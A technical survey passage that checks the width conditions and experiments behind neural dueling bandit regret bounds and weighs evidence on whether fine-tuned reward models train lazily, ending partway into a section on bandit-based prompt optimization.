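The regret bound for NDB-UCB holds only if the network is wide enough. Verma and colleagues list four conditions on the width m, and the two strictest require m to grow as T^14. The networks in their simulations have 50 units per hidden layer.

### How far training can move the weights

Every condition starts from a bound on the distance between the trained weights θ_t and the initial weights θ0. The argument is the one for NeuralUCB, now with the logistic loss: at θ0 each past duel contributes log 2 and the penalty ½mλ‖θ − θ0‖² is zero. If training ends with a loss no higher than this, the penalty alone can't exceed t log 2 after t rounds, and therefore

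‖θ_t − θ0‖ ≤ √(2 log 2 · t/(mλ)) ≤ 2√(t/(mλ)).

This uses only the penalty and the zero initial output. It holds at any width and for any outcomes, including random ones.

In the linear model the weights are u = √m(θ − θ0), so the bound on their length is 2√(t/λ). With λ = 1, the bound is 89 after 2,000 rounds, whatever the network's width. The length of u can itself grow as √t. If each duel has a feature difference of length 1 that is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, fitting it adds a separate component of length 0.40, and u has length 0.40√t after t rounds. But d̃ is then proportional to T, which makes the regret bound vacuous.

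### From the radius to a power of T

For a ReLU network with L layers of weights, an earlier result that Verma and colleagues take from Zhou and colleagues bounds the linearization error by a constant times τ^(4/3)·L³·√(m log m), where τ is the distance from θ0. With τ = 2√(t/(mλ)), this becomes

ε = C·m^(−1/6)·√(log m)·L³·(t/λ)^(2/3).

Verma and colleagues print the last exponent as 4/3. This looks like a slip, because τ already contains the square root of t, so raising it to the power 4/3 gives t^(2/3). Bae and Lee start from nearly the same radius and get 2/3. The bound on the change in gradients has a similar slip, with t^(1/3) in place of t^(1/6). Neither slip invalidates the theorem, since the printed error terms are larger than the correct ones whenever t exceeds λ. They only make the required width larger than necessary.

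The proof requires three quantities to stay below a constant. Two contribute to the confidence radius, and the third is 6Tε, the linearization error summed over all rounds. Because the errors shrink only as m^(−1/6), a factor of T^a in an error becomes a factor of T^(6a) in the required width m.

| Quantity to keep constant | Width as printed | Width with corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gradients, in the confidence radius | T^8 | T^7 |
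| Linearization error, in the confidence radius | T^14 | T^10 |
| Linearization error, summed over rounds | T^14 | T^10 |

For 2,000 rounds, the horizon in Bae and Lee's experiments, T^14 is 1.6 × 10^46 and T^10 is 1.0 × 10^33. The conditions apply to m/(log m)³, which raises the required widths to about 3 × 10^52 and 7 × 10^38, even with every other factor set to 1. One of the conditions also contains L^21, which is about 10^10 for two hidden layers. Even without the logarithm and L^21, a network with two hidden layers of 10^33 units would have about 10^66 weights.

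Proofs that follow gradient descent to the end of training require wider networks. Bae and Lee's width condition contains T^16, which comes from the distance between the weights that gradient descent reaches and the exact minimizer of the linearized loss. They multiply this distance by the largest eigenvalue of the design matrix, but its square root would suffice and would lower T^16 to T^13. Verma and colleagues avoid the term entirely by assuming that training reaches a stationary point. In NeuralUCB, one correction to the exploration bonus is of order t^(19/6)·m^(−1/6), so keeping it below a constant requires a width m of order T^19.

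### The condition on the smallest eigenvalue

The remaining condition is

m ≥ C·T⁴K⁴L⁶·log(T²K²L/δ)/λ0⁴.

The width requirement comes from the lemma that writes the true reward as a linear function of the tangent features, which needs the finite-width kernel matrix to be within λ0/2 of its limit H. If each entry of a matrix with TK rows is off by e, the whole matrix can be off by TK·e, so every entry must be accurate to about λ0/(TK). Because the error per entry falls as m^(−1/4), the width m must grow as the fourth power of TK/λ0.

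With 2,000 rounds, five arms and λ0 = 0.1, this condition requires a width of 10^20, far less than the other conditions do. But a sublinear regret bound requires λ0 to fall at least as fast as 1/√T, which multiplies the required width by T².

For n contexts spread uniformly over a sphere in five dimensions, the results of Karhadkar and colleagues imply that λ0 is between the orders 1/n and 1/√n. With n = TK = 10,000, the condition then requires a width between the orders 10^24 and 10^32. A single pair of similar contexts can also make λ0 this small. If two feature vectors are 0.0001 apart, λ0 is at most of order 0.0001, and the required width is at least of order 10^32. The condition is therefore hardest to meet when the contexts are alike, which is also when the regret bound is most useful.

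### The algorithms that ran

Verma and colleagues simulated five arms with five features each, used a network with about 2,800 weights, and repeated every experiment 20 times. In Bae and Lee's main experiments, the learner chooses one of five arms at a time and observes success or failure. These experiments use 20 features and ten repetitions. Both groups' experiments differ from their proofs in the algorithm as well as the network width.

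| | Dueling theorem | Verma and colleagues | Bae and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | order T^10 or more | 50, two hidden layers | 20, two-layer network |
| Gradients in the bonus | initial | current | current |
| Penalty | ½mλ‖θ − θ0‖² | λ‖θ‖² | λ‖θ‖² |
| Design matrix | full | full | diagonal |
| Size of the bonus | set by a formula | fixed multiplier of 1 | data-dependent, times a tuned constant |
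| Training | stationary point every round | 50 steps every 20 rounds | 100 steps every 50 rounds |

Zhou and colleagues had already taken similar shortcuts with NeuralUCB, using 20 or 100 hidden units and a tuned multiplier.

The first step of the proof no longer holds when the penalty pulls the weights toward zero. This penalty limits the length of θ_t itself, so the distance from θ0 no longer has to shrink as the network gets wider. A linear approximation also works poorly around zero, because a ReLU network with a hidden layer has zero output and zero gradient there.

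Verma and colleagues recompute the gradients of all past arms at the current weights. This avoids the mismatch in NeuralUCB's design matrix but makes the features depend on earlier outcomes. Their multiplier ν is also much smaller than the theoretical value. With λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and κ_μ = 0.105 (the slope for a largest gap of 2), the theorem's ν would be at least 7.9 even if d̃ and B were both zero.

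The scale of the output also matters. Verma and colleagues write the network without the factor √m that Zhou and colleagues include. If the experiments used that formula with initial weights of size 1/√m, each unit's contribution to the output would start at order 1/m. To produce an output of 1, the hidden activations would have to change by amounts comparable to their size, so the network would not train in the lazy regime at any width.

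The diagonal design matrix saves a great deal of memory. On images with 196 pixels and ten classes, Bae and Lee's encoding gives 1,960 inputs, so a network of width 20 has about 39,000 weights. A full matrix would have 1.5 billion entries, while a diagonal one stores a single entry per weight. But a diagonal matrix discards the correlations between features.

| Arm | Uncertainty with the full matrix | With the diagonal matrix |
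|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.45 |

The learner has no information about the second arm, yet the diagonal matrix gives it the same uncertainty as the first. The determinant argument that replaced the number of weights with d̃ also fails, because the log-determinant of a diagonal matrix is a sum over individual weights.

### Regret against linear baselines

The neural algorithms still outperformed the linear ones on the squared and cosine rewards, even when Verma and colleagues multiplied the squared reward by up to four and tried cosines with amplitudes of up to 10. Regret rose as they increased the number of arms or features from 5 to 25. They tuned the bonus only for the linear versions of their algorithms and used the resulting value for the neural ones, so tuning does not explain the neural algorithms' advantage.

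Bae and Lee compared five algorithms over 2,000 rounds on three synthetic rewards and three classification datasets (handwritten digits, mushrooms and space shuttle data). The two linear methods had the highest regret and NeuralLog-UCB-2 had the lowest, with NCBF-UCB, the single-arm algorithm of Verma and colleagues, in between. NeuralLog-UCB-2 also did best when Bae and Lee restricted the experiment to 10 or 50 distinct feature vectors. Repeating vectors makes λ0 zero, so the theorem as stated does not cover those runs.

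Bae and Lee attribute the improvement over NCBF-UCB to a better dependence on the link slope. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is hard to isolate because a tuned constant multiplies each bonus, and tuning can cancel a constant factor such as 1/√κ_μ. The algorithms would still differ in their variance weighting and in how the bonus grows over time.

### Rewards outside the assumed range

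The dueling theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1. The cosine reward of Verma and colleagues satisfies this, but their squared reward, 10(xᵀθ)², does not. They draw features and parameters between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the five parameters add up to 2.5 on average, so the squared reward can range from 0 to 62.5. Over this range, the smallest slope of the link function, κ_μ, is about 10^(−27). The strictest width conditions contain 1/κ_μ³, which multiplies the required width by about 10^81.

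One of Bae and Lee's rewards is 20cos(xᵀθ), for which they set the reciprocal of the smallest slope to 10. That value is right for rewards up to about 2 in size, but at a reward of 20 the reciprocal is 485 million. They also set the norm bound to 1, but for a two-layer network and contexts of length 1, even a single arm with reward 20 requires a bound of at least 23.

The classification tasks don't fit the logistic model. The correct class always yields 1, but μ reaches 1 only when the reward is infinite, so the smallest slope of μ is zero.

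Large rewards also make lazy training less likely. With the squared reward, the best of five arms typically has a reward more than 10 higher than the worst. In the small example network from the section on the tangent kernel, raising the output by 10 at width 50 requires moving each active weight by 2.8, which is large for weights initialized as standard normal draws. Raising it by 20 at width 20 requires moving each active weight by 8.9. The gradients probably changed substantially in those experiments.

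### How much of the required width is slack

The width the proof requires is sufficient but may be far from necessary, so the algorithms might still work at width 50 for the reason given in the proof. The following rough estimates relax the argument one step at a time, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Cumulative change to the argument | Required width | For 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
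| Corrected exponents only | T^10 | 10^33 |
| Looser error target, tighter sum | T^7 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Smooth activation instead of ReLU | T^3 | 8 × 10^9 |
| Weight change that does not grow with T | T^2 | 4 × 10^6 |

In the second row, linearization may add √T to the regret instead of 1, which would not change the order of the bound. This row also uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to sum the errors in the confidence radius, which replaces a factor of T with √T. The third row assumes that the curvature falls as 1/√m, as in the smooth example network.

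For the last row, the confidence ellipsoid suggests that the length of u is at most B + β√(κ_μ/λ), which stays bounded if d̃ does. With d̃ = 10, B = 2 and the values of κ_μ, λ and δ above, this bound is 17 instead of 89. A proof would have to establish the ellipsoid and the smaller radius together, since each depends on the other. The required width grows with the square of the length, so restoring the factor of 17² raises the last entry from 4 million to about 1.2 billion.

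These changes reduce the requirement by a factor of about 10^26, so the published conditions are very loose. Even so, the smallest entry in the table is still 80,000 times the width that Verma and colleagues used. The eigenvalue condition, at 10^20, would then be the strictest. The corrected bound on the linearization error after 2,000 rounds, at width 50 and with constants set to 1, is 83, but reward gaps are supposed to be at most 2.

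### Tests that vary the width or the bonus

Bae and Lee did vary the width in one experiment, on logged data from a fashion retailer. In each event the algorithm chose among five items, and the event counted only if its choice matched the item the site had shown. The table gives the total clicks across five runs of 2,000 counted events each, calculated from the reported click rates.

| Algorithm | Width 20 | Width 50 | Width 100 |
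|---|---|---|---|
| NCBF-UCB | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| NeuralLog-UCB-1 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| NeuralLog-UCB-2 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| NeuralLog-TS-1 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| NeuralLog-TS-2 | 41 | 51 | 49 |

The two linear methods got 21 and 24 clicks, about as many as the three neural UCB algorithms. Bae and Lee conclude that their algorithms remain competitive at widths far below what the theory requires, but the data can't show much about width. With about 20 clicks per entry, chance alone produces differences of five or more. Going from 20 to 100 units also lowers the bound on the linearization error by only 24%, because halving the bound takes 64 times the width.

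The Thompson sampling (TS) versions got about twice as many clicks as the UCB versions with the same network and loss. This suggests that the exploration rule mattered here, although the comparison doesn't include a random policy.

Removing the bonus is less simple for duels than for single arms because, with a bonus of zero, NDB-UCB chooses the same arm twice in every round and learns nothing. A fair test would keep the trained network and choose the second arm at random, or take the arm with the second-highest estimate. Verma and colleagues suggest occasional random choices when the bonus takes too much computation, but they report no experiments with this method. Their linear baselines replace both the reward estimate and the features in the bonus, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

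Two results described earlier suggest that, for single arms, the trained network matters more than the bonus. NeuralUCB did better than the version with fixed tangent features, and greedy learners that trained all their weights had the lowest regret in Terekhov's digit test. Zhou and colleagues had expected NeuralUCB to do better, because the tangent kernel does not seem to capture the full power of networks in supervised learning either. Verma and colleagues also draw new arms in every round, and doing so gives even a greedy single-arm learner a wide range of data.

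Small networks therefore probably do well because they learn a reward that a linear model cannot fit, using features that change during training. The bonus may also help. A direct test for duels would compare NDB-UCB with a version that fits a logistic regression to the initial tangent features, at widths from 50 to several thousand and with the theorem's output scaling and penalty. If lazy training explains the results, the two should perform alike even at width 50. If the trained network does better at small widths and its advantage shrinks as the width grows, the advantage comes from feature learning.

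## Whether fine-tuned reward models stay near their starting weights

The networks in the dueling experiments start from random weights and must learn every useful feature along with the preferences. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model that already has many of these features, so its weights may need to change much less. If they change little enough, training is lazy, and a linear model in the network's gradients at the pretrained weights describes what the reward model learns.

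### How developers train a reward model

A developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its output layer, which predicts the next word, with a new scalar head. The layers below the head, called the backbone, turn a prompt-answer pair x into an embedding e(x). The head multiplies this embedding by a weight vector v to give the reward h(x) = vᵀe(x). Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on a fixed set of comparisons, typically in one or two passes.

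In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used a fairly standard recipe to train reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They made two passes over as many as 106,000 comparisons, using AdamW with 16 comparisons per step and a learning rate of 10^(−5). They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at rank 32, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin trainable matrices.

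Such recipes usually have no penalty toward θ0, so the theory puts no limit on how far the weights move, because its radius is proportional to 1/√λ. Only the number and size of the steps limit the movement. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so 9,600 steps (two passes over 77,000 comparisons) can move a weight by about 0.1 if all the steps go in the same direction, or by about 0.001 if the directions are random. If the entries of an adapter's random factor start at around 0.01, the relative change could be from 10% to tenfold, so the recipe alone does not show whether training is lazy.

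### When the backbone stays frozen

If training updates only the head, the reward is exactly linear in the trainable weights, as in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example.

A small network on top of frozen embeddings is the closest practical match to the theorems. It starts from random weights, and the developer can choose its width, penalize distance from θ0, and build it from two halves whose initial outputs cancel. In the small example network with output scaling 1/√m and width 1,000, raising a reward by 2 moves each active weight by about 0.13, compared with a typical starting size of 1, so training would be close to lazy.

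With other choices, the same kind of network learns features. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer reward model on Gaussian inputs, where the true reward depends on a single hidden direction. Each unit's weight vector starts nearly orthogonal to that direction, with a typical dot product of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. They prove that gradient steps bring a constant fraction of the units close to the hidden direction, which is a large change in the features. Their learner observes noisy rewards instead of duels, and only the hidden layer is trained, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a Bradley-Terry loss. It does show that a small reward model need not be lazy.

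### A head that starts at zero

Suppose now that the backbone trains too, and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the backbone's weights. The reward's gradient is e(x) with respect to the head and J(x)ᵀv with respect to the backbone. The empirical kernel, meaning the inner product of the actual network's gradients, is therefore

K(x, x') = e(x)ᵀe(x') + vᵀJ(x)J(x')ᵀv.

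*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives the same split for language models that generate text.

Setting v to zero gives every input an initial reward of zero, as the theorems require. But it also removes the second term, so the backbone's weights contribute no tangent features and the initial kernel is just the kernel of the embeddings. The linearized model is then a linear head on frozen embeddings.

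If a reward model whose head starts at zero were lazy around its starting point, training the backbone would bring no advantage over training the head alone. So a model that clearly outperforms the best linear head on the same frozen embeddings cannot be lazy in this sense.

Making a random head ten times smaller doesn't solve the problem, because it divides the initial rewards by ten but the backbone's part of the kernel by a hundred. It is better to keep the head at a normal size and subtract the initial output, as Chizat and colleagues did for image classifiers.

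If the head starts at zero, the backbone's part of the kernel is zero only for the first step, because that step changes the head. How much the kernel changes afterwards depends on the length of the embedding. The table shows this for the model h(x) = vψx, with one head weight v and one backbone weight ψ, when gradient descent with small steps starts from v = 0 and raises the output at x = 1 to 1.

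| Starting value of ψ | Final v | Growth of the kernel | Linear approximation of the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 124% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 12% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02% | 0.99995 |

When the embedding is long, a small head weight is enough, and the backbone hardly moves. But this depends on the optimizer. Adam and AdamW rescale each weight's gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient moves about as fast as any other. If v and ψ move by equal amounts, the kernel in the last row grows by 2%, a hundred times more than under gradient descent. In a real reward model, this rescaling applies to every trainable weight in the backbone.

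### Full fine-tuning of classifiers

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reports the first systematic measurements. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 examples per class. In their main setting, they append a phrase with a blank to the input, such as "It was ...", and compare the model's scores for filling the blank with "great" or "terrible", so the model needs no new head.

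They tested two properties. The first test evaluated the linear approximation at the fine-tuned weights and required it to achieve at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The second compared the kernel before and after training and required an average relative change of less than 2 per entry. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed both tests. The table shows results for four tasks, with models trained using Adam on 64 examples per class. For Adam, their kernel uses the signs of the gradients, because early in training Adam behaves as if it used only the signs.

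| Task | Accuracy before training | Linear approximation | Fine-tuned | Relative kernel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 0.34 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 0.36 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 0.59 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 0.62 |

The linear approximation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the film reviews but only about a quarter to a third of it on the entailment tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The kernel test is also very lenient, since a kernel whose entries all fell to zero would have a relative change of 1 and still pass. Even on the film reviews, the entries changed by about a third on average.

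Reward models have a new head, so another of their experiments is more relevant. They added a new classification head, trained it with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model. They compared the result with a kernel method that uses the gradients from before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracies with 512 examples per class.

| Task | Fill-in-the-blank: fine-tuned | Fill-in-the-blank: kernel | New head: fine-tuned | New head: kernel |
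|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.0% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 76.3% | 74.2% | 70.9% | 55.7% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 78.4% | 67.4% | 77.8% | 57.6% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 89.1% |

If fine-tuning were lazy, the kernel method should do about as well. With a new head, its accuracy is 5 to 20 points lower than fine-tuning's on three of these four tasks. Equal accuracy would not prove that fine-tuning is lazy, since two different methods can solve the same task. On news topics, the kernel method matches fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam at its best learning rate still leaves the lazy regime. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate would have solved the task within that regime.

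Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning becomes lazy if the derivative of the loss with respect to the output vanishes as the width grows. They assume that pretraining learns features, so an update of ordinary size would change the features again. But if the pretrained network already nearly solves the task, this derivative is close to zero and the updates are small. This condition depends on the head. A reward model with a zero head predicts 50% for every duel, so the derivative has size ½ at any width and the theorem does not apply. Malladi and colleagues note that the theorem also excludes randomly initialized heads.

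### Low-rank adapters

A LoRA adapter adds a product BA to a weight matrix W. One factor starts random and the other starts at zero, so the model's output is initially unchanged. The gradient with respect to the random factor is zero because it is multiplied by the zero factor. The gradient with respect to the zero factor is a random projection of the gradient for the full matrix W. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, and Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the rank is large enough. If the head also starts at zero, it blocks the backbone's gradients, so all of the adapter's gradients are zero at the start.

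A rank of 32 is smaller than this argument requires. The standard guarantee preserves the inner products of N gradients to within a relative error of ε when the rank is of order log N/ε². For the 154,000 answers in 77,000 comparisons and an error of 10%, that is about 1,200, ignoring constants. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes another result, that full fine-tuning in the tangent-kernel regime has a solution of rank at most about √N, or 277 for 77,000 comparisons. These ranks are sufficient but may not be necessary, so lower ranks can still work.

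These results assume lazy training and don't show that it occurs. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, do not make this assumption. They distinguish two regimes. The special regime includes the idealized setups where linearization holds. In the generic regime, which they consider more realistic, linearization fails, and they show that training ends either at a global minimum of low rank and small size or at a clearly different solution of high rank and large size. The weights can therefore change little even when a linear approximation is inaccurate. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that few works study LoRA's training dynamics outside the lazy regime.

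Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested whether penalizing distance from the pretrained weights makes LoRA more linear. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with rank 8, then measured how far the weights moved and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearized models, which is zero when the predictions are identical. These are their results for film reviews.

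| Penalty strength | Distance from the start | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The strongest penalty makes the distance almost nine times smaller but reduces the divergence by only 41%, and accuracy falls by more than two points. A divergence of 0.54 is large for a two-class task. It would arise, for example, if the fine-tuned model gave the correct class a probability of 99% and the linearized model gave it 55%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer. This is true when comparing the two ends of the range, but the paper's title is stronger than these results justify. Their theoretical bound on the gap also stays positive when the model is exactly linear, so it can't show that a gap is small.

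### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A policy is a language model that produces answers rather than scoring them. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared each of six published policies with the linear approximation around its starting model. Four policies came from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and two came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

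| Policy | Training | KL divergence from the linear approximation | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement learning | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | reinforcement learning | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | reinforcement learning | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | reinforcement learning | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised | 12.7 | 2.8% |
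| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | supervised | 17.9 | 69.5% |

At a divergence of 0.06, the words the policy produces are typically about 6% less likely under the linear approximation, and at 12.7 they are typically 340,000 times less likely. The share of unchanged weights does not reliably indicate linearity, because the Klear model has more unchanged weights than two of the reinforcement-learning policies but also has the largest divergence.

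Nguyen and colleagues also computed the empirical kernel of a model with 3 billion weights on 256 inputs. The kernel's entries changed only slightly under reinforcement learning and much more under supervised fine-tuning. This is the strongest evidence so far that a large language model can train lazily. But a small divergence from the linear approximation is only informative if the policy moved much farther than that from its starting point. Otherwise, predicting no change would do nearly as well, and the table of results doesn't include that comparison. The approximation also began to fail when they extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

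Like the supervised runs, reward models learn from a fixed dataset. Their task is also narrower than writing long chains of reasoning, so their weights may change less. The numbers for policies aren't enough to tell which group reward models belong to.

### Preference tuning one step at a time

Developers can also use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their formula for the effect of a single training step. The formula contains the empirical kernel at the current weights, not the initial ones, and its error is proportional to the square of the step size.

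A single duel changes a reward model's estimates in the same way, through the difference K(x, winner) − K(x, loser) described earlier, with K computed at the current weights. This holds for any small enough gradient step, whether or not training is lazy. Lazy training is a much stronger condition, in which K stays close to its initial value for thousands of steps and a single kernel describes them all.

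*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies this framework to DPO and describes a "squeezing effect", in which the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer fall during training. This effect should not carry over directly to scalar rewards because rewards, unlike word probabilities, do not have to add up to 1.

DPO would suit the theorems in one respect, because its implicit reward starts at zero for every answer but has nonzero gradients, which avoids the problem of the zero head. The reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current and starting probabilities, and these are equal at the start.

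### Changes in the embeddings

Many papers use centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a general measure of similarity between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same geometry. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered embedding kernel matrices. At the last layer of a reward model, it therefore measures how much the first term of the model's kernel has changed, apart from its overall scale. If we rescale the old kernel to best fit the new one, the remaining relative error is √(1 − CKA²).

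| CKA | Remaining change in the embedding kernel |
|---|---|
| 0.998 | 6% |
| 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 71% |

A CKA of 0.98 still allows a substantial change in the kernel. *PRISM* (2026) reports values above 0.998 at every layer for the reinforcement-learning stage of three language models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds values above 0.98 in layers 0 to 56 of OLMo2-32B, but a reward head takes its input from the last layer, where the embeddings usually change most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), CKA falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 in roughly the last tenth of the layers, a kernel change of 44% to 71%.

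The task alone doesn't determine how much a model changes during fine-tuning. *SliceFine* (2025) reports high CKA on two paraphrase tasks, which it calls consistent with a lazy regime, but lower CKA on film reviews as the rank of the update grows. Yet film reviews were one of the clearest cases of lazy training in the few-shot experiments of Malladi and colleagues.

CKA may also miss the changes that matter for duels. It compares embeddings across a whole dataset, where differences between prompts can dominate the score. A duel depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. The kernel on these differences could therefore change substantially while CKA stays close to 1.

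### Evidence from reward models themselves

No published work appears to have measured the weight change, the kernel change or the accuracy of the linear approximation in a reward model built from a language model. The available evidence is about how these models behave.

Christian and colleagues scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". When Christian and colleagues trained both kinds on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, leveled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000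 comparisons or more, and models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

Lazy training would produce this pattern because two pretrained models have different kernels. Trained on the same comparisons, they would extrapolate differently to one-word answers, which are probably rare in the data. But a model that changes its features can also keep much of what it learned in pretraining, so a persistent bias doesn't show that training was lazy.

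The linear approximation could be tested directly with little compute, because Christian and colleagues have released model checkpoints from these experiments. The test would evaluate the approximation at the final weights and compare its reward differences on new pairs with those of the trained model. This doesn't require storing the gradients. The baseline should be a linear head on the frozen embeddings.

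### Why lazy fine-tuning would not satisfy the theorems

Even if such a test found that reward models are lazy, the theorems of Verma and colleagues would not apply, because they rely on the infinite-width kernel matrix H, which describes a network with random initial weights. A pretrained model's kernel also depends on what the model learned from text, so values of λ0 or B computed from H do not describe that kernel.

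The kernel limit also conflicts with pretraining. Yang and Hu pointed out that pretraining is useful only if the network learns features, which it doesn't do in this limit. Malladi and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that the network learns features in pretraining and behaves like a kernel method only in fine-tuning.

The proofs make two further assumptions that fail in practice. The first is that the initial reward is zero. This holds only if the developer subtracts the initial output or sets the head to zero, and a zero head removes the backbone's tangent features. The second is that the model is a fully connected ReLU network with random initial weights. The proofs bound the linearization error for such networks, but a pretrained transformer with 4,096 units per layer has no such bound.

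### Rebuilding the argument on the empirical kernel

Much of the proof relies on features that are fixed before the first duel, not on the infinite-width kernel. The gradients at the pretrained weights meet this requirement as long as the comparisons were not used to choose those weights.

| Step of the proof | With gradients at the pretrained weights |
|---|---|
| Bound on the noise in the duels | unchanged |
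| Selection rule and sum of uncertainties | unchanged |
| Effective dimension | computable from the gradients of the available pairs |
| Linear representation of the reward | exact if the gradients of all listed answers are linearly independent |
| Small linearization error | needs an assumption or a measurement |
| Convergence of training | needs a penalty toward the pretrained weights and a new proof |

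In the fourth row, the linear model only has to represent the correction f(x) − h(x;θ0), where h(x;θ0) is the initial reward. If the pretrained model already ranks answers well, this correction may be small, which would reduce B.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar structure for neural models of how an environment changes. It assumes that, with high probability, the linearization holds in a neighborhood of the initial weights. Given those weights, the linearized model has fixed and bounded features, so the linear theory applies. One would have to check the linearization assumption for a pretrained network.

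The linear approximation must be very accurate for the regret bound to be useful. If every reward difference is within 0.01 of its linear approximation, the predicted win rates are off by at most 0.0025. With the constants used earlier for a wrong link function and a largest gap of 2, this adds about 0.29 per round to the regret bound. An error of 0.1 adds 2.9, which exceeds the largest possible regret per round of 2. A KL divergence of 0.042, the smallest in the table of policies, would correspond to an error of about 0.6 in the reward difference of an evenly matched duel. This comparison is only rough because policies and reward models have different outputs, but it shows that training can look lazy by the usual measures and still be far too nonlinear for the bound.

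A learner could avoid the linearization error by fitting a penalized logistic regression to the pretrained network's gradients instead of training the network. The linear theory would then apply whether or not fine-tuning is lazy, but the predictions would be less accurate, as in the experiments with a new head. If the head starts at zero, this method reduces to fitting a linear head on the embeddings. To avoid this, the learner would first have to fit the head to some initial comparisons. The gradients would then depend on those comparisons, so the confidence bound would have to use only later duels.

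The size of B would remain a problem. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed LoRA kernels on 32 examples and found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. Small eigenvalues help keep the effective dimension low, but they also mean that some rewards require very large weight changes to represent. If the correction has a component of size 0.1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10^(−6), that component alone requires a weight change of length 100. The learner could omit the component, which would cause an error of up to 0.1, but by the calculation above, an error of that size in every duel would be enough to make the bound vacuous.

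## Prompt optimization and response selection with neural dueling bandits

Training only a small network on a frozen language model's embeddings avoids most of the difficulties of analyzing a fine-tuned reward model. Several groups have used neural bandits this way to find good prompts for a language model or to pick the best of its answers. Most of their experiments simulate preferences with a scoring program, and few test whether the gradient bonus contributes to the results.

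### How a prompt becomes an arm

In prompt optimization, the arms are different wordings of an instruction, and an arm's latent reward is how well a language model performs when it receives that wording. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, propose an algorithm called APOHF for a user who can compare answers but has no way to score them:

1. A language model writes a pool of candidate prompts from a few examples of the task or from a first draft.
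2. MPNet, a frozen embedding model, turns each prompt into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units estimates each prompt's reward from this vector. In every round, the learner retrains it with the Bradley-Terry loss on all past comparisons.
4. The learner chooses two prompts much as NDB-UCB does, the first greedily and the second with a gradient bonus.
5. The user sees the answers that the two prompts produce and picks one.

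At the end, the learner recommends the prompt with the highest estimate among those it has tried. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) similarly recommends the first arm of the current pair.

The same method can choose among a language model's answers. The context is the user's question, the arms are answers sampled from the model, and the network takes as input an embedding of the question and answer together.

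### A forerunner with numerical scores

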